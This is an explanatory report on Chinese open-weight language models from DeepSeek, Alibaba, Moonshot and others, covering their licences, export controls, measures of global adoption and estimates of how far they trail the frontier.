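# Chinese open-weight AI models: their role, their effect on competition, and export controls

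## Open-weight models and the Chinese companies that release them

Chinese open-weight AI models are large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that companies in mainland China publish as files for anyone to download and run. The best-known publishers are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Since 2025, Chinese companies have released most of the leading open-weight models. The frontier is the highest capability among publicly available models at a given date. The main frontier labs, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, hold that position and sell their best models only as a service. Analysts usually measure how far Chinese open-weight models are behind by the capability lag, which is the time between a frontier model reaching some level of capability and a Chinese open-weight model reaching it.

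### What a download allows

A language model consists of a design and a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) defines weights as the parameters that determine a model's output in response to an input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. Models process and generate text as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and companies measure and price model use in tokens.

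Many businesses don't hold a model's weights; their software sends requests through an API (application programming interface) to a model on someone else's machines. The operator of those machines can read or refuse each request, raise the price, close the account or retire the model. Customers also lose access when the operator's servers fail. The Straits Times reported in *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model* that DeepSeek's servers were unreachable for about five hours in October 2026. A firm with its own copy of a DeepSeek model could have kept working.

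Users can run a downloaded model on their own computers and keep their prompts and documents there. Privacy depends on where the model runs rather than who made it. A question typed into DeepSeek's app goes to DeepSeek, even though the company also offers the model as a free download.

Users can also train the model further on their own material (fine-tuning), which produces a derivative. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) reports that the American company Deep Cogito made its Cogito v2.1 by fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3. Singapore's national AI programme built a model for Southeast Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen.

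Users can also remove a model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse to help write malware, but further training can undo this. The download also does not include the filters that an API operator runs around a model. Moonshot responded by removing cyber-related data from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to make it less capable at cyber tasks, according to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026).

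Finally, a developer cannot recall an open model once others have downloaded it. The developer can delete the model's page on Hugging Face, the website where most open models appear, but the downloaded copies remain. The weights are only numbers, so they give the developer no way to monitor or disable those copies. The operator of a closed model can correct a dangerous flaw for all users at once, but a flaw in an open model stays in each copy until its holder replaces it.

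All this requires a large enough machine. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026), and according to CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026), its successor needs a server with about eight specialised Nvidia processors. Models with around a billion parameters fit on a phone. Users who want a large model without buying a server can rent access from a cloud company that hosts the published weights. The host then sees their requests, but they can move to another host and keep the same model.

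### Open-weight, open-source and closed

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, use and modify, whereas a closed model's weights never leave the developer. Many people reserve the term "open-source" for models whose developers also share the training data and code, which few do, as Meinhardt and colleagues point out. Someone with only the weights can run and alter a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what data it was trained on.

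Chinese companies and newspapers generally use "open source" in the looser sense. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains that, for AI models, the term mainly means open weights. Nvidia, the American chip company, goes further and publishes most of the training data for its Nemotron models, according to Brand and Lambert's *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (2026).

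Some releases are hard to classify as open or closed. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, so for eleven days K3 was a closed model whose weights Moonshot had promised to release. In November Baidu published only the "base" version of its ERNIE 5.5 Flash, which has learned from text but has not yet had the training that turns a model into a usable chatbot. This base version is an open-weight model, but Baidu's customers will talk to a different version. It is therefore safer to apply the label "open-weight" to a particular set of files than to a company or brand.

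Making a derivative is different from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer needs another model's weights to make a derivative of it, but only its outputs to distil it, so even closed models can be distilled if they are available through an API. DeepSeek combined the two methods when it trained the published weights of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on text generated by its R1 model. It released the resulting smaller models alongside R1.

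### Training compute and mixture of experts

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single additions and multiplications, used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each parameter used on each token of training text, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections.

Moonshot's Kimi K2 serves as an example. It has one trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek*. The estimate is therefore

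6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

If all one trillion parameters had worked on every token, the figure would be about 31 times higher.

The saving comes from a design called mixture of experts. Large parts of the model consist of many small networks, called experts, and a routing mechanism picks only a few of them to process each token. Kimi K3, a larger model of the same type, uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, as *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports from the published configuration. 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active, a little under 4%.

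A headline figure such as "2.8 trillion parameters" therefore overstates how much computation the model needs, but not how much memory, because the next token may use different experts and all of them must be kept in memory. At the usual 16 bits per weight, K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes. Moonshot's download is 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per weight, because the company stores most of the weights at lower precision.

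Chinese companies did not invent the method, which the French company Mistral had already used in its Mixtral model. In late 2024, DeepSeek contributed an especially effective version with many small experts and some shared ones. Because DeepSeek published the design, others could copy it. The two largest models in *K2-Horizon* (2026) follow DeepSeek's layout, and three smaller ones take their dimensions from Alibaba's Qwen3.

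### Two kinds of licence

Developers publish weights under a copyright licence that sets out what users may do with them. The MIT licence, the most permissive in common use, lets users run, change, sell and pass on the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 is nearly as permissive and explicitly allows users to use any patents involved.

Chinese developers moved towards permissive licences during 2025. Meinhardt and colleagues note that Alibaba restricted some versions of Qwen2.5 in 2024 but released Qwen3 under the Apache 2.0 licence a year later. DeepSeek likewise limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use of V3, then released R1 under the MIT licence less than a month later.

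Moonshot has since moved part of the way back. For Kimi K2 it took the MIT licence and added one condition, that very large commercial products display the model's name. Moonshot AI wrote a licence of its own for Kimi K3, with a second and heavier condition for companies that sell access to models. Some cases show where the lines fall:

- A bank that runs K3 only to search its own files needs no further permission, because the licence exempts internal use from both conditions.
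- A small software firm that builds K3 into an accounting program may sell the program freely. It must display "Kimi K3" only if the product passes 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.
- A cloud company that rents out K3 through an API must first sign an agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates earned more than $20 million over any twelve months. All their revenue counts, from whatever source.

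The newsletter Interconnected calls that last threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes the same two conditions for the successor model. DeepSeek has kept to the MIT licence, which Brand and Lambert find notable while other licences become more restrictive. In either case, if a user breaks the terms, the developer's remedy is a legal claim, but the user still has a working model.

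An export control is a law that forbids sending listed goods or technology abroad, or requires an export licence to do so. Unlike a model's licence, which the developer grants to users, an export licence is permission that a government grants to the exporter. Export controls can cover both chips and models. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, under controls run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) proposed requiring approval to send frontier models abroad. Neither kind of licence replaces the other, so a developer can offer a model worldwide under the MIT licence and still need its government's consent to send the files out of the country.

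### The main releases

Meta, the American owner of Facebook, was the early leader in open-weight models with Llama, which it first released in February 2023. Many Chinese laboratories built their early models on Llama, and most Chinese companies still kept their best work closed. Alibaba was an exception, and had been releasing Qwen models for more than a year when it published Qwen2.5 on 19 September 2024.

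DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025 (DeepSeek, 2026). R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Until its release, the strongest reasoning models had been closed. Other companies changed their approach within months. Baidu, whose chief executive had argued for closed models, published the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025. Moonshot released Kimi K2 on 11 July, and Z.ai released GLM-4.5 on 28 July.

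The models of 2026 are much larger. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April, and Moonshot released Kimi K3, almost three times the size of K2, in July. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. It has as many parameters as K3, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with far more post-training, the stage after a model has learned from text, when the developer trains it to carry out tasks. Tencent released the weights of Hy4 on 20 November, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026).

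### The developers

More than a dozen Chinese organisations publish capable models. Some are large technology groups with many other products, and others are start-ups that focus mainly on models. A third group, which Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls application-first companies, began training models for their existing businesses after R1's release. This group includes the phone maker Xiaomi and the delivery company Meituan. The table shows the position in late 2026. Its entry for Alibaba is based on Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), and the size of Hy4 comes from a September press release from Tencent.

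| Developer (models) | Type of company | Leading model | Weights and licence | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Listed technology and cloud group | Qwen3.8, 2.4 trillion parameters | Promised in July 2026; Qwen3 is public under Apache 2.0 | Xinhua; Meinhardt and colleagues |
| DeepSeek | Private start-up, financed by the hedge fund High-Flyer | V4.1-Flash-1017, 552 billion parameters | Public; MIT | Brand and Lambert |
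| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | Private start-up, worth about $50 billion | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2.8 trillion parameters | Public; Moonshot's own licence | Metro Libre; Mint |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (GLM) | Start-up from Tsinghua University, now listed in Hong Kong | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 is public; GLM-4.5 came under MIT | CafeF; *K2-Horizon*; Meinhardt and colleagues |
| MiniMax | Start-up, now listed in Hong Kong | MiniMax-M3 | Public | *K2-Horizon*; The Straits Times |
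| Tencent (Hy) | Listed technology group | Hy4, 770 billion parameters | Public | TechNode; Tencent |
| Baidu (ERNIE) | Listed search and technology group | ERNIE 5.5 Flash, 280 billion parameters | Base version public | CafeF |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | Listed maker of phones and electronics | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Public | Brand and Lambert |

Although these companies compete, Alibaba and Tencent both hold stakes in Moonshot and Z.ai. Alibaba has its own cloud business and can maintain a range of models, from ones that fit on a phone to the largest, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have less computing power and have tended to concentrate on a single flagship model each. Z.ai is also on the Entity List, the US register of foreign organisations to which nobody may supply controlled US items without an export licence.

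ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is missing from the table because it publishes only selected models and components. Its main AI business is the chatbot Doubao, which passed 100 million daily users in December 2025.

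## How much of the world's open-weight use is Chinese

Nobody can directly measure how much people use open-weight models, because developers cannot monitor downloaded copies. Researchers rely on four indirect measures. Downloads are requests for a model's files on a public website. Derivatives are adapted versions of a model that people upload with a tag naming the original. Tokens served are the amount of text that a hosting platform processes with each model. Research use is the number of scientific papers that used a model. Estimates of the Chinese share range from 17% to more than 70%, mostly because the studies count different things.

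### Downloads

Nearly all download statistics come from Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used the site's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025. It counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. That left 851,000 models of every type, including image generators, speech recognisers and embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search engines. Among models less than a year old, Chinese organisations had 17.1% of downloads between August 2024 and August 2025 and American ones had 15.8%, the first time China had led. More than half of the downloads were not attributed to a country, because 33.8% were of models from unaffiliated individuals and 23.8% were of models from international or online groups.

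Longpre and colleagues set the age limit because automated software tests may download a model each time they run. The tests of vLLM, a popular program for running models, keep downloading a small Meta model from 2022 that hardly anyone uses. A revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that old embedding models dominate the recent figures if the limit is removed, and that a stricter limit of six months shows the same trends more sharply.

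These automated downloads can be very numerous. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a machine-drafted digest of Hugging Face's summer report, gives the example of a small embedding model from 2021. Users and their programs downloaded it 1.55 billion times in seven months of 2026, although only 5,156 people had "liked" it. No model from 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) avoided the problem by tracking about 1,500 models that generate text and leaving out embedding models and image generators. The models came from developers headquartered in the United States, China or Europe. The report counted every request for a model's files as a download. By this measure, Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025. From November 2023 to March 2026, they had 1.15 billion downloads, against 723 million for American models and 163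 million for European ones.

Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million of those downloads, or 82% of the Chinese total. The other Chinese developers together had about 208 million, less than a third of the American figure. China's lead in downloads therefore depends on Alibaba, and much of it comes from small models. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined.

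Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of all downloads in the ATOM data. They are cheap to run and convenient for automated tests. Lambert and Brand estimate that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion. Hugging Face's spring report (2026) found a smaller difference. Among the top ten models in each size class, a typical model with 1 to 9 billion parameters had about four times as many downloads as a typical model above 100 billion.

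Downloads can also understate use. A bank that downloads a DeepSeek model once and serves millions of customers from its own copy adds one download. Cloud companies, too, may store a copy and never download it from Hugging Face again. By contrast, a student who reloads a small Qwen model every morning for a month adds thirty downloads, even under the stricter rule of Longpre and colleagues. The figures also leave out other download sites, above all Alibaba's ModelScope, so they probably understate the use of Chinese models in China.

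The difference between sites may explain part of a dispute about Qwen's popularity. In August 2026 Alibaba announced that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads, which Rai (2026) reported as the total for six months in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. Hugging Face had counted 2.045 billion for the year so far, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. Alibaba's figure is nearly 50% higher, but Qwen was far ahead on either count. Hugging Face counted 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta in the same year.

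### Large American models

To compare models of different sizes, Lambert and Brand introduced the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM). They divide models into seven size classes and compare each new model with others of its class at the same age:

RAM = the model's downloads after *t* days ÷ the tenth-highest download count in its size class after *t* days.

A score above 1 means the model is ahead of that tenth-place mark. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 17 after a week and 11 after two months. DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 never reached 1, although both were among the best-known Chinese releases of their time.

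These results do not show that large Chinese models generally do badly. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5, scored 20 after a month, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 rose from 1.6 after a week to 9.6 after three months. The two American models also had weaker competition. In their class (100 to 250 billion parameters), GPT-OSS 120B had 37.8 million downloads by May 2026, while the runner-up, an old Mistral model, had 6.1 million. DeepSeek V3.2 was in the class above 250 billion and competed with DeepSeek's own R1 and V3.

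American models do better when compared by size class than in total downloads. In May 2026 they were the most downloaded in four of the seven classes, with Llama leading two and GPT-OSS two. Qwen led the two smallest classes and DeepSeek the largest. Alibaba's advantage comes from publishing many fairly popular models, while American downloads depend more on a few successful ones, some of them several years old.

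### Derivatives

Making a derivative takes more effort than downloading a model, so derivatives are better evidence that developers have chosen to build on it. Lambert and Brand identified derivatives by the tag uploaders use to name the original model. They counted only those with more than five downloads and excluded copies that only convert a model to another file format. The Chinese share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Alibaba's Qwen again made up almost all of this, with 69%. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026.

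The number of Qwen derivatives depends on the definition. Hugging Face's spring report gave 113,000, or more than 200,000 counting every model with a Qwen tag. Constellation Research quotes the summer report as giving 151,448 for Qwen and 82,506 for Google. Qwen's figure was 2.6 times Meta's, and users were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. Alibaba claims more than 300,000.

File conversions are one reason for caution about such totals. The AI Wire reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers. A conversion shows that somebody wanted to run the model, but it adds nothing new to it. The totals also don't measure how much each derivative is used. A hobbyist's experiment counts as much as a model that a large company uses every day, and a version that the company keeps private isn't counted at all.

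Derivatives also make it harder to decide which models count as Chinese. A study that credits downloads to the uploader counts Deep Cogito's adaptation of DeepSeek-V3 as American, while a study of derivatives adds it to the Chinese share. According to The AI Wire, most American open models released in 2026 with more than 100 billion parameters were built on Chinese ones.

### Tokens served

Token counts come closest to measuring actual use, because a platform records tokens only when someone runs a model. The main public source is OpenRouter, which routes developers' requests to hundreds of models from different companies. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the platform, found that open models handled about a third of the traffic by late 2025. Chinese open models had 1.2% of all tokens in one week of late 2024 and nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025.

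The share has grown since then. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* (July 2026) put Chinese models above 30% in every week since 8 February, peaking at 46%. The average for the year before was 11%. Weekly figures for the autumn are in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), and in the state newspaper Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*. The last column of the table divides the Chinese figure by the platform's total.

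| Week in 2026 | All tokens (trillions) | Chinese models | American models | Chinese share of all tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–13 September | 127 | 61.2 | 21.8 | 48% | Yicai Global |
| 5–11 October | 172 | 86.7 | 19.0 | 50% | Global Times |
| 16–22 November | 210 | 111.2 | 19.2 | 53% | Yicai Global |

These shares are minimums. The November figures cover only the nine most-used models, six of them Chinese, and the earlier figures seem to have a similar limit, because more than a third of each week's tokens are in neither country's total. The share can also change quickly. Based on Yicai Global's growth rates, the leading Chinese models had about 61% of all tokens in the week before the November figure, though part of the drop that followed may come from a change in which models made the top nine. In the November figures, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 alone processed 65 trillion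 tokens, or 31% of all tokens on the platform.

The rankings also group models by country, not by whether their weights are public. Tencent's Hy4 preview, for example, ranked fifth in October, about six weeks before Tencent released Hy4's weights. The figures therefore include both open and closed Chinese models, although the most-used one is open.

Headlines often give higher shares because they use a smaller total. In February 2026 many articles reported that Chinese models had 61% of the market. ITC.ua's *Китайские ИИ-модели захватили 61% глобального рынка* explains that this was 5.3 trillion of the 8.7 trillion tokens that went to the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in one week. OpenRouter processed 12.1 trillion tokens in total that week, so the 5.3 trillion made up 44% of the platform's use. Lambert and Brand's figure of 72.7% for January 2026 is narrower still, because it counts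 only the ten most popular open models and excludes closed ones.

OpenRouter's users are not typical of AI users. They are mostly developers who want to switch easily between models, and programming made up more than half of the tokens by the end of 2025. A company that only wants GPT or Claude can buy access directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and never appear in the data. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use OpenRouter because its model selection and user base are limited and it favours models that have no API elsewhere.

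Because switching models is easy, shares on OpenRouter can rise and fall within weeks. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash came out in December 2025 and by January 2026 had 27.2% of the tokens among the top ten open models, with no comparable rise in downloads. Meta's share of that total fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, because none of its Llama models was still in the top ten. People were still downloading Llama and building derivatives of it.

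Token counts are also a poor guide to the number of users or the value of their work. A coding agent may read the same files many times while fixing one bug, and people use cheap models for jobs they wouldn't pay to run on an expensive one. Yicai Global notes that Chinese companies still struggle to turn this traffic into revenue.

### Use in research papers

Scientific papers have an advantage over the other measures because they usually show where the users work. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million full-text articles for the names of language models. Names such as Falcon and Gemini can refer to other things, and authors often mention models they did not use, so Dunivin trained classifiers to separate these cases. The classifier for actual use was right 89% of the time. Another classifier removed statements that the authors had used a chatbot to help write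 the paper. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

Dunivin then separated papers that used one model family from those that used several. A paper that compares many models may include Qwen only because reviewers expect to see it, whereas using a single family reflects a choice. In 2026, 44.0% of single-family papers used an open-weight family. Chinese models made up 60.5% of that use, or about 27% of all single-family papers. Qwen was used in 22.0% and Llama in 8.6%. OpenAI's GPT models were still the most used, at 44.2%, down from 80.9% in 2023.

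Much of the Chinese lead comes from researchers in China. After adjusting for differences such as date and field, Dunivin estimated that among 2026 papers that used a single model family, 37.1% of those with a Chinese institutional affiliation used a Chinese open model and 15.0% used another open-weight model. For papers with no visible link to China, the shares were 9.2% and 18.5%. Chinese models therefore had only about a third of open-weight use in this second group, where models such as Llama and Gemma were still ahead.

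The result is important for interpreting the other measures because total downloads or derivatives do not show how much of the activity comes from China. But it would be wrong to apply the one-third figure to businesses. Researchers can have different needs from companies, and a paper published in early 2026 may describe work done a year earlier, when fewer Chinese models were available.

### Why 17%, 41%, 56% and 70% can all be correct

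In its spring report, Hugging Face put the Chinese share of downloads over the past year at 41%. This figure and the others differ in what they count and when:

| Chinese share | Share of what | What counts | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.1% | Downloads of models of every type, from any uploader | One download per user per day, for models under a year old | August 2024 to August 2025 | Longpre and colleagues |
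| 41% | Downloads on Hugging Face | No filters specified | Year to March 2026 | Hugging Face |
| 56% | Downloads of about 1,500 language models from three regions | Every request | November 2023 to March 2026 | Lambert and Brand |
| 70% | New derivatives of those models | Uploads with more than five downloads | February 2026 | Lambert and Brand |

The choice of denominator affects the lowest figure, 17.1%, the most. In the data of Longpre and colleagues, 57.6% of downloads were of models from individuals or groups not linked to a country. Excluding those leaves 42.4% of downloads and raises the Chinese share to 40% (17.1 ÷ 42.4).

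Some of the downloads not assigned to a country were of Chinese models. The online community around LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, accounted for 16.4% of all downloads in the same period. Its members mostly convert other developers' models. When they upload a converted Qwen model, its downloads are counted under the community instead of Alibaba, so the 17.1% figure excludes them.

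The shares also depend on which downloads are counted. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* included a table from the same research project in which China had 44.2% of downloads and the United States 27.9%. The table lists 2.7 billion downloads for China alone, more than the paper's total of 2.2 billion for all countries over five years, so it evidently includes repeated downloads. Longpre and colleagues say that their public dashboard uses less precise data than the paper. Individuals and online groups have only 21% of the downloads in the table, so it probably also counts converted models under their original developers.

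The remaining difference is mostly due to the periods the figures cover. Lambert and Brand's 56% counts all downloads since November 2023, of which Chinese models had 1.15 billion out of 2.04 billion. The same calculation gave 29% in March 2025, when Chinese models had 97 million of 339 million. Of the 1.7 billion downloads added over the next year, 62% were of Chinese models. The cumulative figure is lower because it includes the years when Mistral and Llama led, while the 70% for derivatives covers a single month.

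Chinese models' share certainly grew between the two periods, but it is harder to say how much of the rise from 17% to 41% reflects real growth, because Hugging Face does not explain how its figure treats repeated downloads or converted models. The ATOM figures are better evidence of growth because Lambert and Brand used largely the same method throughout.

### Share of all AI use

Chinese models' share of open-weight use is a poor guide to their share of all AI use, because most people use closed models. According to ITC.ua, the venture capitalist Martin Casado estimated that about 80% of start-ups that use open models run on Chinese ones. This figure is often mistaken for a share of all start-ups. If one start-up in four used open models, for example, 80% of those would be 20% of all start-ups.

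No complete count of AI use exists, but the large platforms have published some figures. a16z's *State of AI*, which introduced the OpenRouter study, compared OpenRouter's one trillion tokens a day in late 2025 with about 8.6 trillion on OpenAI's API. Google's Gemini API processed about 14 trillion a day in the same quarter, according to *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, an article from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics (SUFE). In a week when Chinese open models had 30% of OpenRouter's traffic, they would have handled about 0.3 trillion tokens a day there, slightly more than 1% of the three services' combined total.

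OpenRouter has since grown about 29-fold, to 30 trillion tokens a day in November 2026, and the leading Chinese models handled almost 16 trillion of them. What share of the total this represents depends on how fast the other two services grew in the meantime:

- If OpenAI and Google still processed the same amount as in late 2025, the Chinese models on OpenRouter would have 30% of the combined traffic.
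- If the two companies' traffic had grown fivefold, the share would be 11%.
- If it had grown as fast as OpenRouter's, the share would be about 2%.

The first case is unrealistic, because AI use has risen sharply everywhere. A share between 2% and the low teens is more plausible, but it is only a rough guide to API use. The calculation leaves out chatbot apps and the APIs of Anthropic and other American companies, which would lower the share if counted. It also leaves out DeepSeek's own API and the copies that companies run on their own machines, which would raise it.

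The largest unknown is how much open-weight models are used within China. The SUFE article gives a national total of about 140 trillion tokens a day, when OpenRouter was processing about three trillion. China's total is several times the combined API traffic of OpenAI and Google in late 2025, though it may cover more kinds of use. Only part of it runs on open-weight models, since ByteDance, for one, keeps most of its models closed. If even a fifth of those tokens came from open models, that would be 28 trillion a day, nearly as much as OpenRouter's traffic in November 2026.

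## How far the best Chinese open models trail the frontier

Estimates of the capability lag in 2026 range from about three months to more than eight months. Evaluators test different skills, and "how far behind" can refer to several different gaps.

### Lags, score gaps and hidden models

Suppose a Chinese open-weight model comes out on date T and scores S on some test. If the first frontier model to score at least S came out on date D, then

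lag = T − D.

The score gap is the difference between S and the best score of any public model on date T. On a chart of scores against dates, the score gap is the vertical distance between the model and the frontier, and the lag is the horizontal distance.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed the frontier by 4.4 months on the index of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. K3 scored 157.33. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to pass that score, on 5 March 2026, and K3 went on sale on 16 July. The lag is 4.7 months if measured to the release of K3's weights instead. K3 scored 5.15 points below the index leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.48.

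The 4.4-month lag applies only to the level K3 reached. The lag at Fable 5's level can't be measured until a Chinese open model reaches that level.

The gap between open and closed models includes open models from every country. In practice, it has been the same as the gap for Chinese open models since DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, because the best open model on Epoch AI's index was always Chinese from then until at least August 2026. The gap between American and Chinese models also includes closed Chinese models. One of these, Alibaba's API-only Qwen 3.6 Plus, had the highest Chinese score for a week in spring 2026, until Z.ai released GLM-5.1. Epoch found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

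None of these figures covers models that companies have built but not released. For those, the relevant sum is

gap between the laboratories = public lag + time the American lab held its model back − time the Chinese lab did.

Epoch AI warns that the leading closed labs sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so public scores may understate the gap. For example, if a frontier lab releases a model five months after building it and a Chinese company releases an equivalent one month after building it, a six-month gap between the releases means the Chinese company was ten months behind. Outsiders rarely know how long labs hold their models before release.

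### How evaluators estimate the lag

The US government's AI testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able the pupils are and how hard the questions are at the same time. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and

probability of solving the task = σ(θ − δ),

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when capability and difficulty match. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then reports capability on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten.

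CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Part of the improvement over V4 Pro's eight-month lag may come from the choice of tests. The V4 Pro evaluation included abstract reasoning puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%, but the GLM-5.2 report has no results for abstract reasoning.

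The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also combines many benchmarks into one scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model and looked for the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up with the leading model if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations.

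This lenient rule produced an average lag of four months. Requiring the open model to score higher outright would raise the average to six months. The six-month figure is closer to the definition of lag used here, although the four-month figure is better known.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) estimates the lag using the Intelligence Index, published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It matches GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, which is 3.4 months older. Epoch's scores for the same month put the same model 6.9 months behind, about twice as far.

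Another measure, popularized by the evaluator METR, is a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a 50% success rate. A study described in 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452* applied this measure to offensive cybersecurity, using ten professionals' estimates of how long tasks take. The best models had a time horizon of 3.2 hours, and Z.ai's GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier.

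On blind-vote leaderboards, users pick the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and the votes determine each model's Elo rating, as in chess. In late April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had 1,565 points on Arena's web-development board and GLM-5.1 had 1,534. By the usual Elo formula, users would prefer Opus only about 54% of the time. The investor Tunguz says the best open and closed models were about level on Chatbot Arena for nearly a year after DeepSeek's R1, until GPT-5.2 and Fable 5 pulled ahead. Votes are good evidence of what users like, but a user comparing two web pages may not notice a security flaw in the code.

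### Converting points into months

A score gap can be turned into an approximate lag if the frontier's rate of progress is known:

lag in months ≈ 12 × score gap ÷ points the frontier gains per year.

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has gained 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, Kimi K3's gap of 5.15 points comes to 12 × 5.15 ÷ 14 ≈ 4.4 months, the same as the lag counted from release dates. The table repeats the calculation for 6 points a year, which was the pace of non-reasoning models, and for 28, a hypothetical doubling of the current rate.

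| Frontier's gain per year | Lag implied by a gap of 5.15 points | Gap implied by a lag of 4.4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 10.3 months | 2.2 points |
| 14 points | 4.4 months | 5.1 points |
| 28 points | 2.2 months | 10.3 points |

If the frontier advanced twice as fast, a Chinese company that stayed 4.4 months behind would see its score gap double. The blogger thezvi similarly argues in *On Kimi K3* that K3 is fewer months behind than earlier models were, but that each month now contains more progress. He estimates that K3 is at least four months behind, and probably six.

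Converting a score gap into months works badly just after a big release. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out one day after GPT-5.5 Pro and trailed it by 12.5 points, which converts to 10.7 months. It trailed the previous leader, GPT-5.4 Pro, by 9.3 points, or 8.0 months. The lag counted from release dates was 8.5 months in both cases.

Epoch's average gap for early 2026 was 8 points. At 14 points a year, that is almost seven months, well above the four months in Epoch's published headline. Most of the difference presumably comes from the lenient 5% rule.

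### From the spring to November 2026

The next table applies the release-date method to Epoch's scores, with R1 included for comparison.

| Chinese open model | Release | ECI score | First frontier model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1.1 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 months |
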